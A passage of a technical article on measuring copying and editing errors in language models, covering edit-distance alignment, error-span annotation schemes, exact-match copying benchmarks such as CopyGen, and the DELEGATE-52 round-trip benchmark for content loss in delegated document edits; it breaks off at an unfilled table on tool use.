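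The edit distance between two texts is a single number, but several alignments may achieve it. At the character level, there are three ways to get from "do not exceed" to "do exceed" with four deletions. A program can delete "not" and the space after it, or "not" and the space before it. It can also keep the "o" of "not" and delete the "o" of "do", which would confuse anyone reading the highlighted changes. Comparing whole words avoids the ambiguity in this example, but repeated words can cause it too. If a model copies only 299 of 300 b's, there is no way to tell which one is missing.

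These ties are harmless when the alignments differ only in where they place an error, but they are a problem when the alignments differ in the types of error. Suppose a model changes "5 mg" to "mg 5". The distance is two, and a program can reach it with two substitutions, or by keeping one word and counting the other as both omitted and added. The benchmark reports either no omissions or one, depending on how the program breaks the tie. The total is the same either way, so it is more reliable than the separate counts. A benchmark that publishes separate counts should state its rule for ties.

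Programs also differ in how they count a substitution. Many file-comparison tools allow only insertions and deletions, so replacing a word counts as two edits. Outputs C and D would then score 2 and B would still score 1, so a wrong dose would count twice as much as a missing "not". Huidrom and Belz avoid this double counting by defining a substitution so that it cannot also be an omission plus an addition.

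Their definition is hard to automate, however, because it depends on what the text was meant to convey. Suppose "Take 5 mg of warfarin daily" becomes "Take 5 mg of warfarin orally". Edit distance pairs "daily" with "orally" and counts one substitution. A pharmacist would probably count two errors, because the model dropped how often to take the drug and added how to take it. Matching words by position usually works for copied text, but it can mislead when a model has rewritten a passage.

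Edit distance has a more serious weakness, which is that it has no operation for moving text. If a model copies a contract but puts a 100-word clause several pages too late, edit distance will normally count 100 omitted words and 100 added words. The score would be the same if the model had deleted the clause and invented a different one of the same length for the later page. MQM's accuracy types don't include moved passages either. Huidrom and Belz treat reordering as a kind of substitution, since the fix is to rearrange what is already there.

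A program can find most moved passages by searching for each omitted passage among the additions. The search needs a minimum length, or it will match every missing "the" with some extra "the". Whoever writes the specification must then decide whether order matters. It does for the steps of a procedure, but perhaps not for a list of names.

Edit distance counts the extra copy of a duplicated passage as an addition, as Huidrom and Belz do, but does not show which of two identical copies is the extra one. Repetition can be dangerous even though it adds no new information. If a medication list contains the warfarin line twice, a nurse might give the dose twice.

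### Choosing the unit

The choice of unit can change the ranking of the four outputs. Speech recognition researchers often remove punctuation before comparing words, which would give D a score of zero. If each punctuation mark is a separate unit, the source has 15 units, D has an error rate of 6.7%, and A has four additions because its extra full stop now counts. If the unit is a clause, the source has two units and all four outputs score one, since A adds a clause and the others each alter one. If the unit is the whole instruction, the distance can only be zero or one, so it tests only for an exact match.

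Comparing character by character suits text where any character can matter, such as an API key. It is also safer for Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. A program that compares words in these languages must first split the text into words, and it may split the source and the output differently.

For structured data, the record is often the most useful unit to count. A ledger entry with both the wrong date and the wrong account is still only one entry to repair. But counting records doesn't show how much of each one is wrong, so it works best alongside a finer measure.

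### How many edits make one error

People marking errors rarely count word by word. In the study by Lommel and colleagues, the average mistranslation covered 2.13 words, so counting each word as an error would have roughly doubled the total. Error lengths also varied widely, so no fixed conversion from edits to errors would work for individual texts.

Perplexity changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Edit distance counts five substitutions in ten words. The last three are adjacent, so the total falls to three if neighboring edits count as one error. A journalist might count the whole change as one error, a misquotation.

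Freitag and colleagues gave their annotators several rules for counting errors. Annotators had to mark errors as finely as possible, so two mistranslated words in a sentence counted as two errors. If several errors affected the same stretch of text, they marked only the most severe. They also marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there were more. This limit keeps a long segment from dominating the score, but it would hide most of the errors if a model garbled a long list, and a computer counting errors doesn't need it.

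One mistake can also affect several places. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe a system that translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data into a computer. This verb takes a different auxiliary from the verb for entering a place, so the auxiliary was wrong too, and the annotator marked the same mistake twice. Copying errors are rarely linked by grammar in this way, but they often repeat. A model that misspells a company's name will probably misspell it throughout a contract. W3C's terminology includes "recurring error conflation", which reduces the count when errors of the same type affect the same string.

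Whether to count a repeated error once or every time it appears depends on the purpose of the count. Forty identical misspellings in a contract are one fault to someone studying why the model fails, but forty to someone who has to correct the contract by hand. A benchmark can serve both readers by reporting the number of individual edits, the number of errors after grouping, and the rule it used to group them.

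### Marking text that is not there

An annotator marks an addition or a substitution by highlighting the wrong words in the output, but an omission leaves no words to highlight. Annotation schemes therefore use several other methods to mark omissions, and each method records different information.

The most direct solution is to highlight the missing words in the source. Freitag and colleagues allow this, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires it, with annotators marking omissions only in the source and additions only in the translation. Highlighting the source records which words are missing but not where they should have appeared in the translation.

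Kocmi and colleagues instead put the word "[MISSING]" after every translated segment, and annotators highlight it if the translation leaves something out. They avoided marking the source so that the method would also work for audio and video translation. The method is quick, but it doesn't record which words are missing or where in the segment they belong. Each segment seems to have only one "[MISSING]", so annotators would have to record two omissions in the same segment with a single mark.

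*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) adapts this method for models that act as annotators. The model gives the positions of the first and last characters of each error, or writes "missing" for both if the translation omits something. The prompt also classes an opening such as "Here is the translation" as a major error.

In Huidrom and Belz's scheme, annotators mark both texts. For an omission, they highlight the missing content in the input and link it to an empty span in the output, roughly where the content should have been. For an addition, the empty span is in the input. In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) had models mark the output in a similar way. In their example, a translation says that a man "forgot the documents" when the German says he forgot to bring them, and the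 model inserts an empty pair of tags after "forgot".

Yeom and colleagues compared tags with two other ways for a model to report an error. Quoting the words that contain the error is ambiguous if they occur more than once, as "mg" does in the warfarin instruction. Giving character positions is precise, but language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a character and tend to miscount characters. With OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, tags matched human annotations best, scoring 27.05 out of 100, compared with 22.57 for positions and 19.70 for quoted words. With the older GPT-4.1, quoting did slightly better than tags.

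Marking omissions requires an extra rule in languages written without spaces. In English, an annotator can mark the space where a word should have been, but Chinese and Japanese have no such space. Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, tell annotators to mark the whole unit immediately after the omission. If the missing item belongs to a particular word, as a Japanese particle does, annotators mark that word instead.

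One of their examples is a Chinese translation of "1 wifi name" that lacks a classifier, the small word that Chinese requires between a number and a noun. Using a general list of error types, one annotator labeled the omission a missing determiner and the other chose a catch-all category. Both chose the same label once the list included missing classifiers. However, when annotators mark an omission by highlighting the word after it, anyone who doesn't know the rule may think that the highlighted word, which is correct, is wrong.

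The way a scheme marks omissions can determine whether they count. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, the official program for scoring error detection compared the characters a system highlighted with those human annotators highlighted. According to Yeom and colleagues, it ignored omissions marked "missing". A system could therefore overlook all of them without losing a point. Marking omissions with empty tags would probably not have helped, because empty tags contain no characters to compare.

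This is easier in verbatim tasks, because the alignment shows which words are missing and where. For output B, a program can record that source word 8, "not", is missing between output word 7, "do", and output word 8, "exceed". It can measure the omission by the length of the missing source text, so that a dropped paragraph no longer has a length of zero.

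## Exact match and what copying benchmarks have found

Most copying benchmarks report exact match, which gives an output a score of 1 if it equals the required text and 0 otherwise, averaged over all items. This is simpler than an alignment, which can show which words a model dropped, added or replaced. Benchmarks usually normalize both texts before comparing them, so the result also depends on what the normalization removes.

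### When all-or-nothing scoring is right

Exact match suits text that is useless unless it is perfect, such as an API key or a hash, which is a short string that a program computes from a file so that others can check that the file hasn't changed. A hash with one wrong character fails the check, as does one with twenty, so partial credit would make no sense. Exact match also needs no annotators and no rules about units or ties.

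Exact match hides too much about errors in prose, because any imperfect copy scores 0. All four warfarin outputs score 0, and so does a copy of 300 b's, whether it is one letter short or tens of thousands too long. *Copying Under Repetition* describes an extreme case in which a small experimental model scored 0% on strings of 2,000 identical letters. When given the correct text so far, the model predicted every letter correctly but never the end of the string.

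Exact match also falls as texts get longer, even if the model is equally careful throughout. Suppose a model gets each token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word) wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Its chance of copying n tokens perfectly is then

exact match = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a constant error rate of 0.1% per token copies 100 tokens perfectly 90% of the time, 1,000 tokens 37% of the time and 4,000 tokens 2% of the time. A lower score on longer texts is therefore weak evidence that length itself causes errors, unless the score falls faster than a constant error rate predicts.

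In some related tasks, the error rate per step does rise with length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on repetitive tasks without tools, such as replacing every letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet. The study fitted the formula, which assumes a constant error rate per step, to 19 sets of results and rejected it for all of them. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task, so the error rate must have risen with length. Replacing letters is harder than copying them, and these models date from 2025, so the lengths at which accuracy collapsed probably don't apply to copying by newer models.

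### Copying repetitive strings

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested copying directly with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. One task used binary strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, with 50 strings in each of five length bands. Another asked the models to convert lists of 200, 300, 400 or 500 readings to Python, with 50 samples per length. All of these inputs are far shorter than the models' context limits.

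GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. With 50 samples, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so chance could explain small differences between the models but not failures this frequent.

The researchers chose repetitive strings. For one kind, a program starts with a single symbol and repeatedly replaces the string with two copies of itself separated by a random symbol, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. In another kind, 95% of the symbols are a's. The list readings come from simulated signals that repeat every 2 to 10 values.

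A further experiment separated the effect of repetition from that of length. Every string had 1,000 letters, made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 letters and then randomly flipping 2% to 30% of the letters in the string. With fewer flips, the strings were more regular, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus copied them less accurately.

*Copying Under Repetition* compares how models copy random and repetitive strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and type. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times on repetitive strings and never on random ones. Leading models copy random strings accurately, so Wen and colleagues' title should not be taken to mean that these models cannot copy in general. The results apply to text that keeps repeating itself, such as sensor readings. Legal boilerplate might cause similar trouble, but it repeats far less than these strings.

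The test's reasoning settings and scoring rules also affect its scores. Wen and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for Gemini, and these models might do better if they could work through the string first. The scoring was lenient for the lists, where the program compared only the numbers, so a model that never added the brackets would pass. It was harsh for the strings of a's and b's, where the program kept every "a" and "b" in the reply, so an opening such as "Here is a copy" would cause a perfect copy to be marked wrong.

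### How a model loses its place

An ordinary program copies by position, so to write the 50th word, it looks up the 50th word of the source. Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models copy partly by position and partly by a shortcut, in which they search the source for the last few words they wrote and write whatever comes next. The shortcut works well as long as those words occur only once in the source.

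Suppose a model is copying "Take 5 mg in the morning and 10 mg in the evening." The phrase "mg in the" appears twice, followed first by "morning" and then by "evening". If the model confuses the first occurrence with the second, it writes "Take 5 mg in the evening", an omission of six words that loses one of the two doses. If it confuses the second with the first, it goes back to "morning" and writes part of the sentence twice, which is an addition. The same kind of slip can also cause a substitution. When a regular pattern contains one irregular letter, most of the matching places in the source are followed by the regular letter, so the model may write that letter instead.

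A current model is very unlikely to fail on such a short sentence, because it can match longer stretches of text. But even long stretches recur in a long, repetitive string.

Copying by position is hard to learn because the distance between a word and its copy depends on the length of the source, and standard ways of encoding position make it easier for a model to look back a fixed distance than a varying one. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) with only one layer and a standard position encoding cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers are enough for much longer strings. Large models have many more layers, so the problem seems to be what they learn rather than what they could represent.

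The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the encoding. The researchers gave each token a row and a column number and started a new row at every line break, so a word and its copy on the next line share a column. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way and fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. It then copied 92.0% of strings about 4,000 tokens long, while a matching model with the standard encoding copied none. Fine-tuning an ordinary Qwen3-8B on the same copying data did not solve the problem.

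These experiments make the explanation plausible, but they used small models. The researchers could not examine the internals of closed models such as GPT-5.5, which may also fail for other reasons. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula to the accuracy of three models at reversing lists. In this formula, small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism that retrieves earlier text, add up as the list gets longer. This would explain why accuracy falls with length, but not why repetition makes copying so much worse.

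Stopping at the right point is a separate difficulty. When a model copies a long run of identical letters, the last few letters look the same whether it has written 299 or 300. *Copying Under Repetition* proves that, for one class of transformers, another letter no longer changes the prediction after a long enough run, so a model of this class that copies the whole run correctly can never stop. The proof does not cover RoPE, the position encoding that most leading models use. But small RoPE models trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters correctly copied an average of only 26% of strings near that length made of one repeated letter.

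### Contracts, articles, code and keys

The strings in these tests are artificial. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, a different team from the one that tested quotes from medical guidelines, built a benchmark with three kinds of real text and one kind of random text:

- **Contracts (141 test items):** find several clauses by their headings in a contract from a US securities filing, and return them in JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs.
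- **Scientific articles (145):** return the passage of a biomedical article that begins with given words and contains a requested detail.
- **Code (229):** briefly explain part of a Python program, then quote it.
- **Random keys (250):** copy a made-up private key, which consists of many lines of random characters.

Before scoring, they removed blank lines and spaces at the start and end of the output, and for code they also ignored differences in spacing. These are the exact-match scores without any special training:

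| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.03% | 77.24% | 97.38% | 99.20% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.84% | 80.00% | 90.83% | 78.40% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.33% | 80.00% | 65.50% | 81.20% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.15% | 41.38% | 96.07% | 42.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.31% | 77.24% | 80.35% | 67.20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.67% | 68.28% | 54.15% | 53.60% |

DeepSeek copied 99.20% of the random keys, which have no grammar or meaning to help it, but failed on nearly half of the contracts, which are written in ordinary English. Its difficulty with the contracts therefore probably doesn't come from reproducing characters.

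Part of the gap arises because each contract item requires several clauses, and an error in any one of them fails the whole item. If every item had four clauses, as the paper's printed example does, and errors were independent, a score of 56% would mean the model got about 87% of the clauses right.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which models fail, and these correspond closely to the three basic error types:

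| Failure | Example | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong token inside the passage | "Ipv" for "IPv" in a random key | Substitution |
| Running past the end | Continuing into the next clause of a contract | Addition |
| Stopping early | Leaving out "Control cells were transfected with empty vector" | Omission |

The early stop happened when a model copying a laboratory procedure treated the end of the first sentence as the end of the passage. When a model copies past the end of a passage, the extra text is easy to miss because it also appears in the source. A program that only checks whether the output occurs somewhere in the document would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the program has to compare the output with the requested passage, and someone has to define where that passage ends.

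### Constraining a model to copy

The same researchers found that models tended to prefer correctly copied tokens to every alternative by a wide margin, and that errors were usually near misses. When a model wrote a wrong token inside a passage, it had typically preferred that token to the right one only slightly. When it ran past the end, it had only slightly preferred the next token of the source to stopping.

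Their method, CopyGen, uses these margins to control how the model chooses its next tokens. It leaves the model unchanged and adds three small networks, which work as follows:

1. CopyGen finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If it has at least five tokens, the first network decides whether the model should start copying.
2. The second network proposes how many more tokens to copy from that place in the source.
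3. The model scores each proposed token. CopyGen subtracts the score of the best alternative, and the third network adds a correction to this margin.
4. CopyGen accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not above zero. Then the process starts again.

In the random key, the margin for "IPv" was just below zero, and the correction raised it enough for the model to write "IPv" instead of "Ipv".

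CopyGen raised average exact match from 51.9% to 70.3% across the three small open models (Ministral-8B and the two Qwen models) and all four tasks. It also made the models about 15 times faster, since they could accept many tokens at once. The gains in exact match were very uneven. On random keys, Ministral-8B improved from 42.80% to 100%, but on contracts the average for the three models rose only from 13.7% to 23.6%.

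Another approach is to build copying into the model from the start. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, argue that the usual output layer makes copying hard to learn because that layer has to choose from the whole vocabulary using a much smaller internal representation. They added a second output that points to an earlier token in the text and repeats it. The model learns when to use this output without examples labeled as copying.

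They tested this by hiding a seven-digit number in long filler text. For models whose ordinary attention covers only the last 256 tokens, the second output raised accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. For models that can attend to the whole text, as many can, accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%. Finding one number is also much easier than reproducing a long passage, so the test provides little evidence about errors in long copies.

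### Unable to copy, or unsure what to copy?

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three small models on examples of each task with the expected answers. Training on 658 contract examples raised Qwen3-4B's score on contracts from 5.67% (8 of 141 items) to 90.07% (127 of 141). The other two models' scores rose to more than 96%.

The model probably learned what the benchmark's answers look like, since 658 examples are unlikely to have taught it to copy English. If that is all it learned, about 119 of its 133 original failures on contracts came from not knowing what to return, and only 14 from an inability to copy. The figure of 119 may be too high, because the training may also have improved the model's copying.

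The results on random keys help check this. On this task Qwen3-4B had 2,250 training examples, more than three times as many, but its score rose only from 53.60% to 56.00%. A request to copy a key is hard to misunderstand, so most of these failures were probably real copying errors, and fine-tuning did little to fix them. The comparison is less clear for the other two models. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 67.20% to 90.00% on keys and Ministral-8B from 42.80% to 98.00%, so it can apparently improve copying too.

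CopyGen's results fit the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues trained it for Qwen3-8B on only code and contracts, it raised the score on scientific articles from 77.24% to 85.52%, almost as much as when the training data included articles. When they trained it on only code and articles, the score on contracts did not change from 16.31%.

In the printed examples, a model would have to guess what to include. One instruction is to return the clause headed "CHOICE OF LAW.", including the heading. The expected answer begins "10.12. CHOICE OF LAW.", so a model that leaves out the clause number fails. Another clause in the same answer contains "201380721_5", apparently a document number from a page footer that landed in the middle of a sentence. The instruction is to copy the text exactly as written, so keeping the number is correct on a strict reading, but many lawyers would want it removed.

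In the example from a scientific article, as printed, the source contains the citation "[33]" but the expected answer omits it, so a perfect copy would score 0. One example can't show how common such mistakes are among the 145 items, but fine-tuning would teach a model to reproduce any that follow a pattern. Some of the improvement on articles could therefore come from the model learning to copy less exactly.

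The wording of the request also affects scores. One paraphrase of the instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's score on articles from 77.24% to 55.86%. On code, one paraphrase lowered its score by 9 points and another raised it by 9. The passages to be copied stayed the same, so these changes probably reflect how the model interpreted the task. On contracts, the score stayed between 14.89% and 16.31% with every wording, perhaps because none of the paraphrases explained the conventions the model was missing.

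This evidence suggests that the contract scores mostly measure whether a model identifies the expected boundaries and format, at least for the small models. Many of DeepSeek's failures probably have the same cause, given its score on keys. Users would still receive the wrong text, but they could fix much of the problem by writing a better specification. To find out how much, researchers could include the first and last words of each clause in the prompt and rerun the test. They could also align each output with the expected clause and count errors at the clause's edges separately from errors inside it.

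### Letting a program do the copying

Many models can now run programs, so they don't have to retype a text to copy it. A model can use a program to copy lines 40 to 62 from one file to another without misspelling anything. This is a good reason for agents to copy long passages with a tool whenever they can, and scores from tests without tools may understate how reliable such agents are.

However, the model still has to choose where the copy starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues tested a mechanical rule that matches the model's output so far to the source and copies the longest continuation. It averaged 92.87% on code, better than CopyGen's 82.68%, but only 12.41% on articles and 0% on contracts and keys, because it cannot reliably identify where a passage should end. A capable model would choose the ends far better than this rule, but a tool would not correct a wrong choice.

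A tool also needs access to the source. If a user pastes a contract into a chat and the application doesn't save it as a file, the model may have to retype the contract into the program that will copy it. When a model quotes a sentence in the middle of an answer, it normally writes the words itself. For agents that work with files, tools therefore make substitutions inside long passages much less of a concern, but they change little for quotations in chat.

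### Results from newer tests

Both benchmarks tested models that have since been replaced, so the scores don't establish the limits of current models. Claude-opus-5's perfect result on quotes from medical guidelines is more recent, but those quotes were short, so the result is weak evidence about copying thousands of repetitive symbols.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, November 2026) reports a more detailed test of seven models, mostly small and inexpensive ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Kutomanov points out that the earlier copying studies count a whole string or passage as wrong, so they cannot distinguish a model losing its place from other errors. In his near-verbatim task, a model must reproduce a text of random, unrelated words and replace certain words according to a list of rules. He aligns each output with the correct answer and separately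 measures whether the model kept its place, whether it made the required replacements correctly, and whether it changed words that no rule covers. He calls the last error a misfire, and it is a clear example of an unauthorized change.

Models lost their place more often when they had more words to replace. In every model, the odds of losing the place were at least 100 times higher when replacements were most frequent than when they were rarest. Accuracy dropped to 50% at between 10 and 36 rules, depending on the model.

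The alignment was necessary because Kutomanov's previous method compared the texts line by line. If a model skipped a line, all the later lines could look wrong even if it had copied them perfectly. When he reexamined GPT-4o mini's old answers, he found that 74% of the words that seemed to have been changed without permission came after the point where the model had lost the structure of the text.

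Misfires were still common in answers that kept their line structure. Dipankar Sarkar, who analyzed those answers independently, found that GPT-4o mini changed words that no rule covered more often than it failed to make a required replacement. In 95% of these unrequested changes, it inserted a replacement word from one of the rules. In 66% of the answers with such changes, the model had made every required replacement, so those answers would have received full marks on a test that checked only the requested changes.

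## Measuring content loss when documents are edited

Kutomanov could check every word because his replacement rules determined the correct answer. Most real edits don't come with a correct answer to check against. If a user asks a model to split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, someone has to prepare the correct files by hand before a program can compare the model's files with them. A benchmark with thousands of edits would need thousands of these handmade answers, often from experts.

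### Undoing the edit

Laban and colleagues get around this problem by having the model undo its own work. For example, they tell the model to split the Hack Club ledger into a file for each expense category, then tell it to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. A model that follows both instructions perfectly will return the original ledger, so the original serves as the answer key. This method, called round-trip evaluation, comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back to see how much of it survives.

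The model M receives the source s with a forward instruction f and returns an edited document t = M(s, f). In a new session, it receives t with a backward instruction b and returns a reconstruction r = M(t, b). The score is sim(s, r), a measure of similarity that is 1 if nothing has been lost. Round trips can also be chained, each starting from the previous reconstruction, so earlier errors carry over.

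The new session prevents the model from looking up the original in the conversation. Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models also can't distinguish forward steps from backward ones.

A model could still get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged both times. GPT 5.4 classified 12,409 individual steps by how much of the edit the model attempted. Models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

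Some mistakes are also reversible. Suppose a British document contains the date 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and the user wants dates in the international format. A model that reads it the American way will write 2026-03-04. If the model makes the same assumption when converting the date back, it will restore 03/04/2026 and lose no points. Laban and colleagues consider it very unlikely that two errors will cancel out, because models' errors are partly random. That assumption is reasonable for occasional slips, but a model may well repeat a misunderstanding.

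A round trip can also fail to reveal that a model left out a necessary change. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models carry a factual edit through the rest of a scientific manuscript. If a user changes a study's sample from 40 people to 4,000, a later reference to "our small sample" has to change too, even though the user didn't mention it. The best of five systems missed about 30% of the hard cases, where the dependent claim is implicit or loosely worded. In a round trip, a model that left "our small sample" alone in both directions would still restore the original. A specification for editing therefore has to cover both the edit and the changes it makes necessary.

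A low score doesn't show which of the two steps caused the damage. *RevGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by checking the edited document directly. Each task is an edit to a document in LaTeX, a typesetting system for scientific writing, and comes with conditions that a program can test, such as that certain text is exactly the same as before. Before testing any model, the researchers confirmed that the intended edit passed these checks and that a deliberately faulty one failed. But someone has to write the checks for every task, and the final test had only 12 tasks.

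Round trips also can't be used to test edits that destroy information, such as shortening a report or rewriting it in a friendlier style. Reordering a document would normally be excluded too, since the new version doesn't show the old order. Laban and colleagues made reordering reversible by telling the model to record the original order in a separate file.

### Fifty-two kinds of document

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026. It covers 52 professional domains with distinctive document types, including recipes, film subtitles, chess games, crystal structures and weaving patterns. There are 310 work environments, each with three parts:

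- a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens
- several reversible edits, usually between five and ten
- 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related topic but irrelevant to the edits

The researchers tested 19 models from six developers on chains of ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

For each domain, they wrote a parser, a program that turns the document into structured elements, and a scorer that compares the elements of two documents. They did this because general-purpose similarity measures tracked damage to the content poorly. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients (with their quantities and units), the steps and the tips. The scorer then compares each part and combines the results:

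score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients, eight steps and two tips, and a model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g. If the ingredient score were the share of correct ingredients, it would be 0.9, and the total would be 0.36 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.96, only four points out of 100 below a perfect score.

The real scorer is probably harsher than the simple version. Laban and colleagues tested their scorers by removing parts of a document, and required that removing K of its N blocks lower the score by at least K/N. If each ingredient, step and tip is a block, losing one of the 20 must lower the score by at least five points, but the simple version deducts only four for a missing ingredient. They also write that the butter error "can severely impact the overall score".

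The weights apply to parts of a recipe, so they don't reflect how serious each error is. In the simple version, if one of the two tips was only to serve the dish with a salad, dropping it would still lower the score by ten points, more than twice the penalty for quadrupling the butter.

The DELEGATE-52 scorer ignores harmless differences that would distort a character count. Writing 0.2 kg for 200 g or listing the ingredients in another order doesn't lower the score. Many of the parsers also ignore extra spaces or a different style of quotation mark. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures content identity, the least strict of the three levels for verbatim tasks, and would not show whether a model had kept a contract's exact wording.

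### Scores after 20 interactions

Every model lost content. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more, for the three best models and three others.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a drop of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
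| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was 50. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain in which most models reached it (17 of 19).

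A short test can be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but were nearly 16 points apart after ten.

Damage accumulates more slowly after the first round trip. If every round trip were as harmful as the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro would finish at 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, and GPT 5.4 at about 56%, but both scored much higher. One likely reason is that most documents have fewer than ten edits, so the chain repeats some of them. In a separate test on one document per domain, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single edit ten times and 66.9 when the edits varied. Twenty interactions without repeated edits might therefore do more damage than the main results show. Even with repetition, losses continued in longer chains, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60 after 100 interactions.

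In May 2026, the researchers responded to public discussion of these results in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and "not a measure of overall model capability, task success, or user outcomes". They put the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. They say commercial systems can reduce the loss with verification steps and specialized tools, but give no measurements of such systems.

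The benchmark also lacks a human baseline, as a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out. A person who had to retype a ledger 20 times would make mistakes too, although few people would edit a ledger that way. In ordinary work, a user might notice a problem after the third edit and correct it. Nobody corrects errors between edits in this test because it is meant to represent work that people delegate without checking.

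The tested models are no longer current. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon approach the maximum score if progress continued at that rate. There seem to be no published scores for later models and no independent replication, so it is unknown whether later models have come close to the maximum.

### A few large failures

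A loss of 25 points usually came from large drops in single round trips rather than slight damage to every document. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. These failures caused 80.9% of the total loss for GPT 5.4, about 86% for the other two leading models and up to 97.0% for the weakest model.

After 20 interactions with one of these models, a document was likely to be either nearly intact or badly damaged, so the average loss describes few actual documents. Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. But only 38.1% of its runs had any, so the affected runs must have lost an average of about 50 points. The same calculation gives about 54 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 48 for GPT 5.4.

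When failures are rare but large, several clean edits in a row are weak evidence that the next one will be clean, so a user has to check after each edit or risk building on a damaged document. If errors were small and evenly spread, a reviewer could estimate the damage from the first few edits.

Some of these drops were probably temporary. GPT 5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but its final loss was only 28.5 points, so its score must have risen in some round trips. A model can only guess at content that the document no longer contains, so some drops more likely came from formatting errors that stopped the parser from reading part of a file until a later edit happened to fix them.

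"Critical" also means something different in DELEGATE-52 than in translation evaluation. An MQM evaluator would call a missing "not" in a safety instruction critical because it could harm the reader. In DELEGATE-52, the same error might lower a long document's score by only a point or two, while a lost set of serving tips could count as a critical failure.

### Size, distractors and type of text

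To test the effect of document size, the researchers cut five long documents down to several lengths and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each length. After two interactions, scores on documents of about 1,000 and 10,000 tokens differed by about seven points. After 20, the model scored 91.4 on the shorter documents and 59.9 on the longer ones. The results are noisy because there were five documents per length, and the 6,000-token versions initially scored higher than the 1,000-token ones, but the trend is much clearer after 20 interactions.

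Distractor files also did more harm as the number of interactions grew. Removing them changed the scores of four GPT models by −0.8 to 3.3 points after two interactions and by 2.8 to 8.4 points after 20. GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. A user can get this benefit by giving the model only the files it needs.

The type of text had a smaller effect. GPT 5.2 did slightly better on repetitive documents and slightly worse on natural prose. Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes copying harder, but they tested far more repetitive text, such as a string that is 95% a's. In DELEGATE-52, a repetitive document might be a table whose rows share the same field names. On average, only 3% to 7% of five-word sequences occur more than once in each of the benchmark's five document categories. Even a document well above that average probably has enough distinctive text for a model to keep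 its place.

Edits that reorganized the whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were harder than local changes to the text. However, each correlation explained less than 1% of the variation in GPT 5.2's scores.

### Why tools didn't help

Laban and colleagues tested four models with tools that let them read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four did worse with the tools than without them, even though copying with a program should prevent retyping errors.

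| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made only by running code |
|---|---|---|---|
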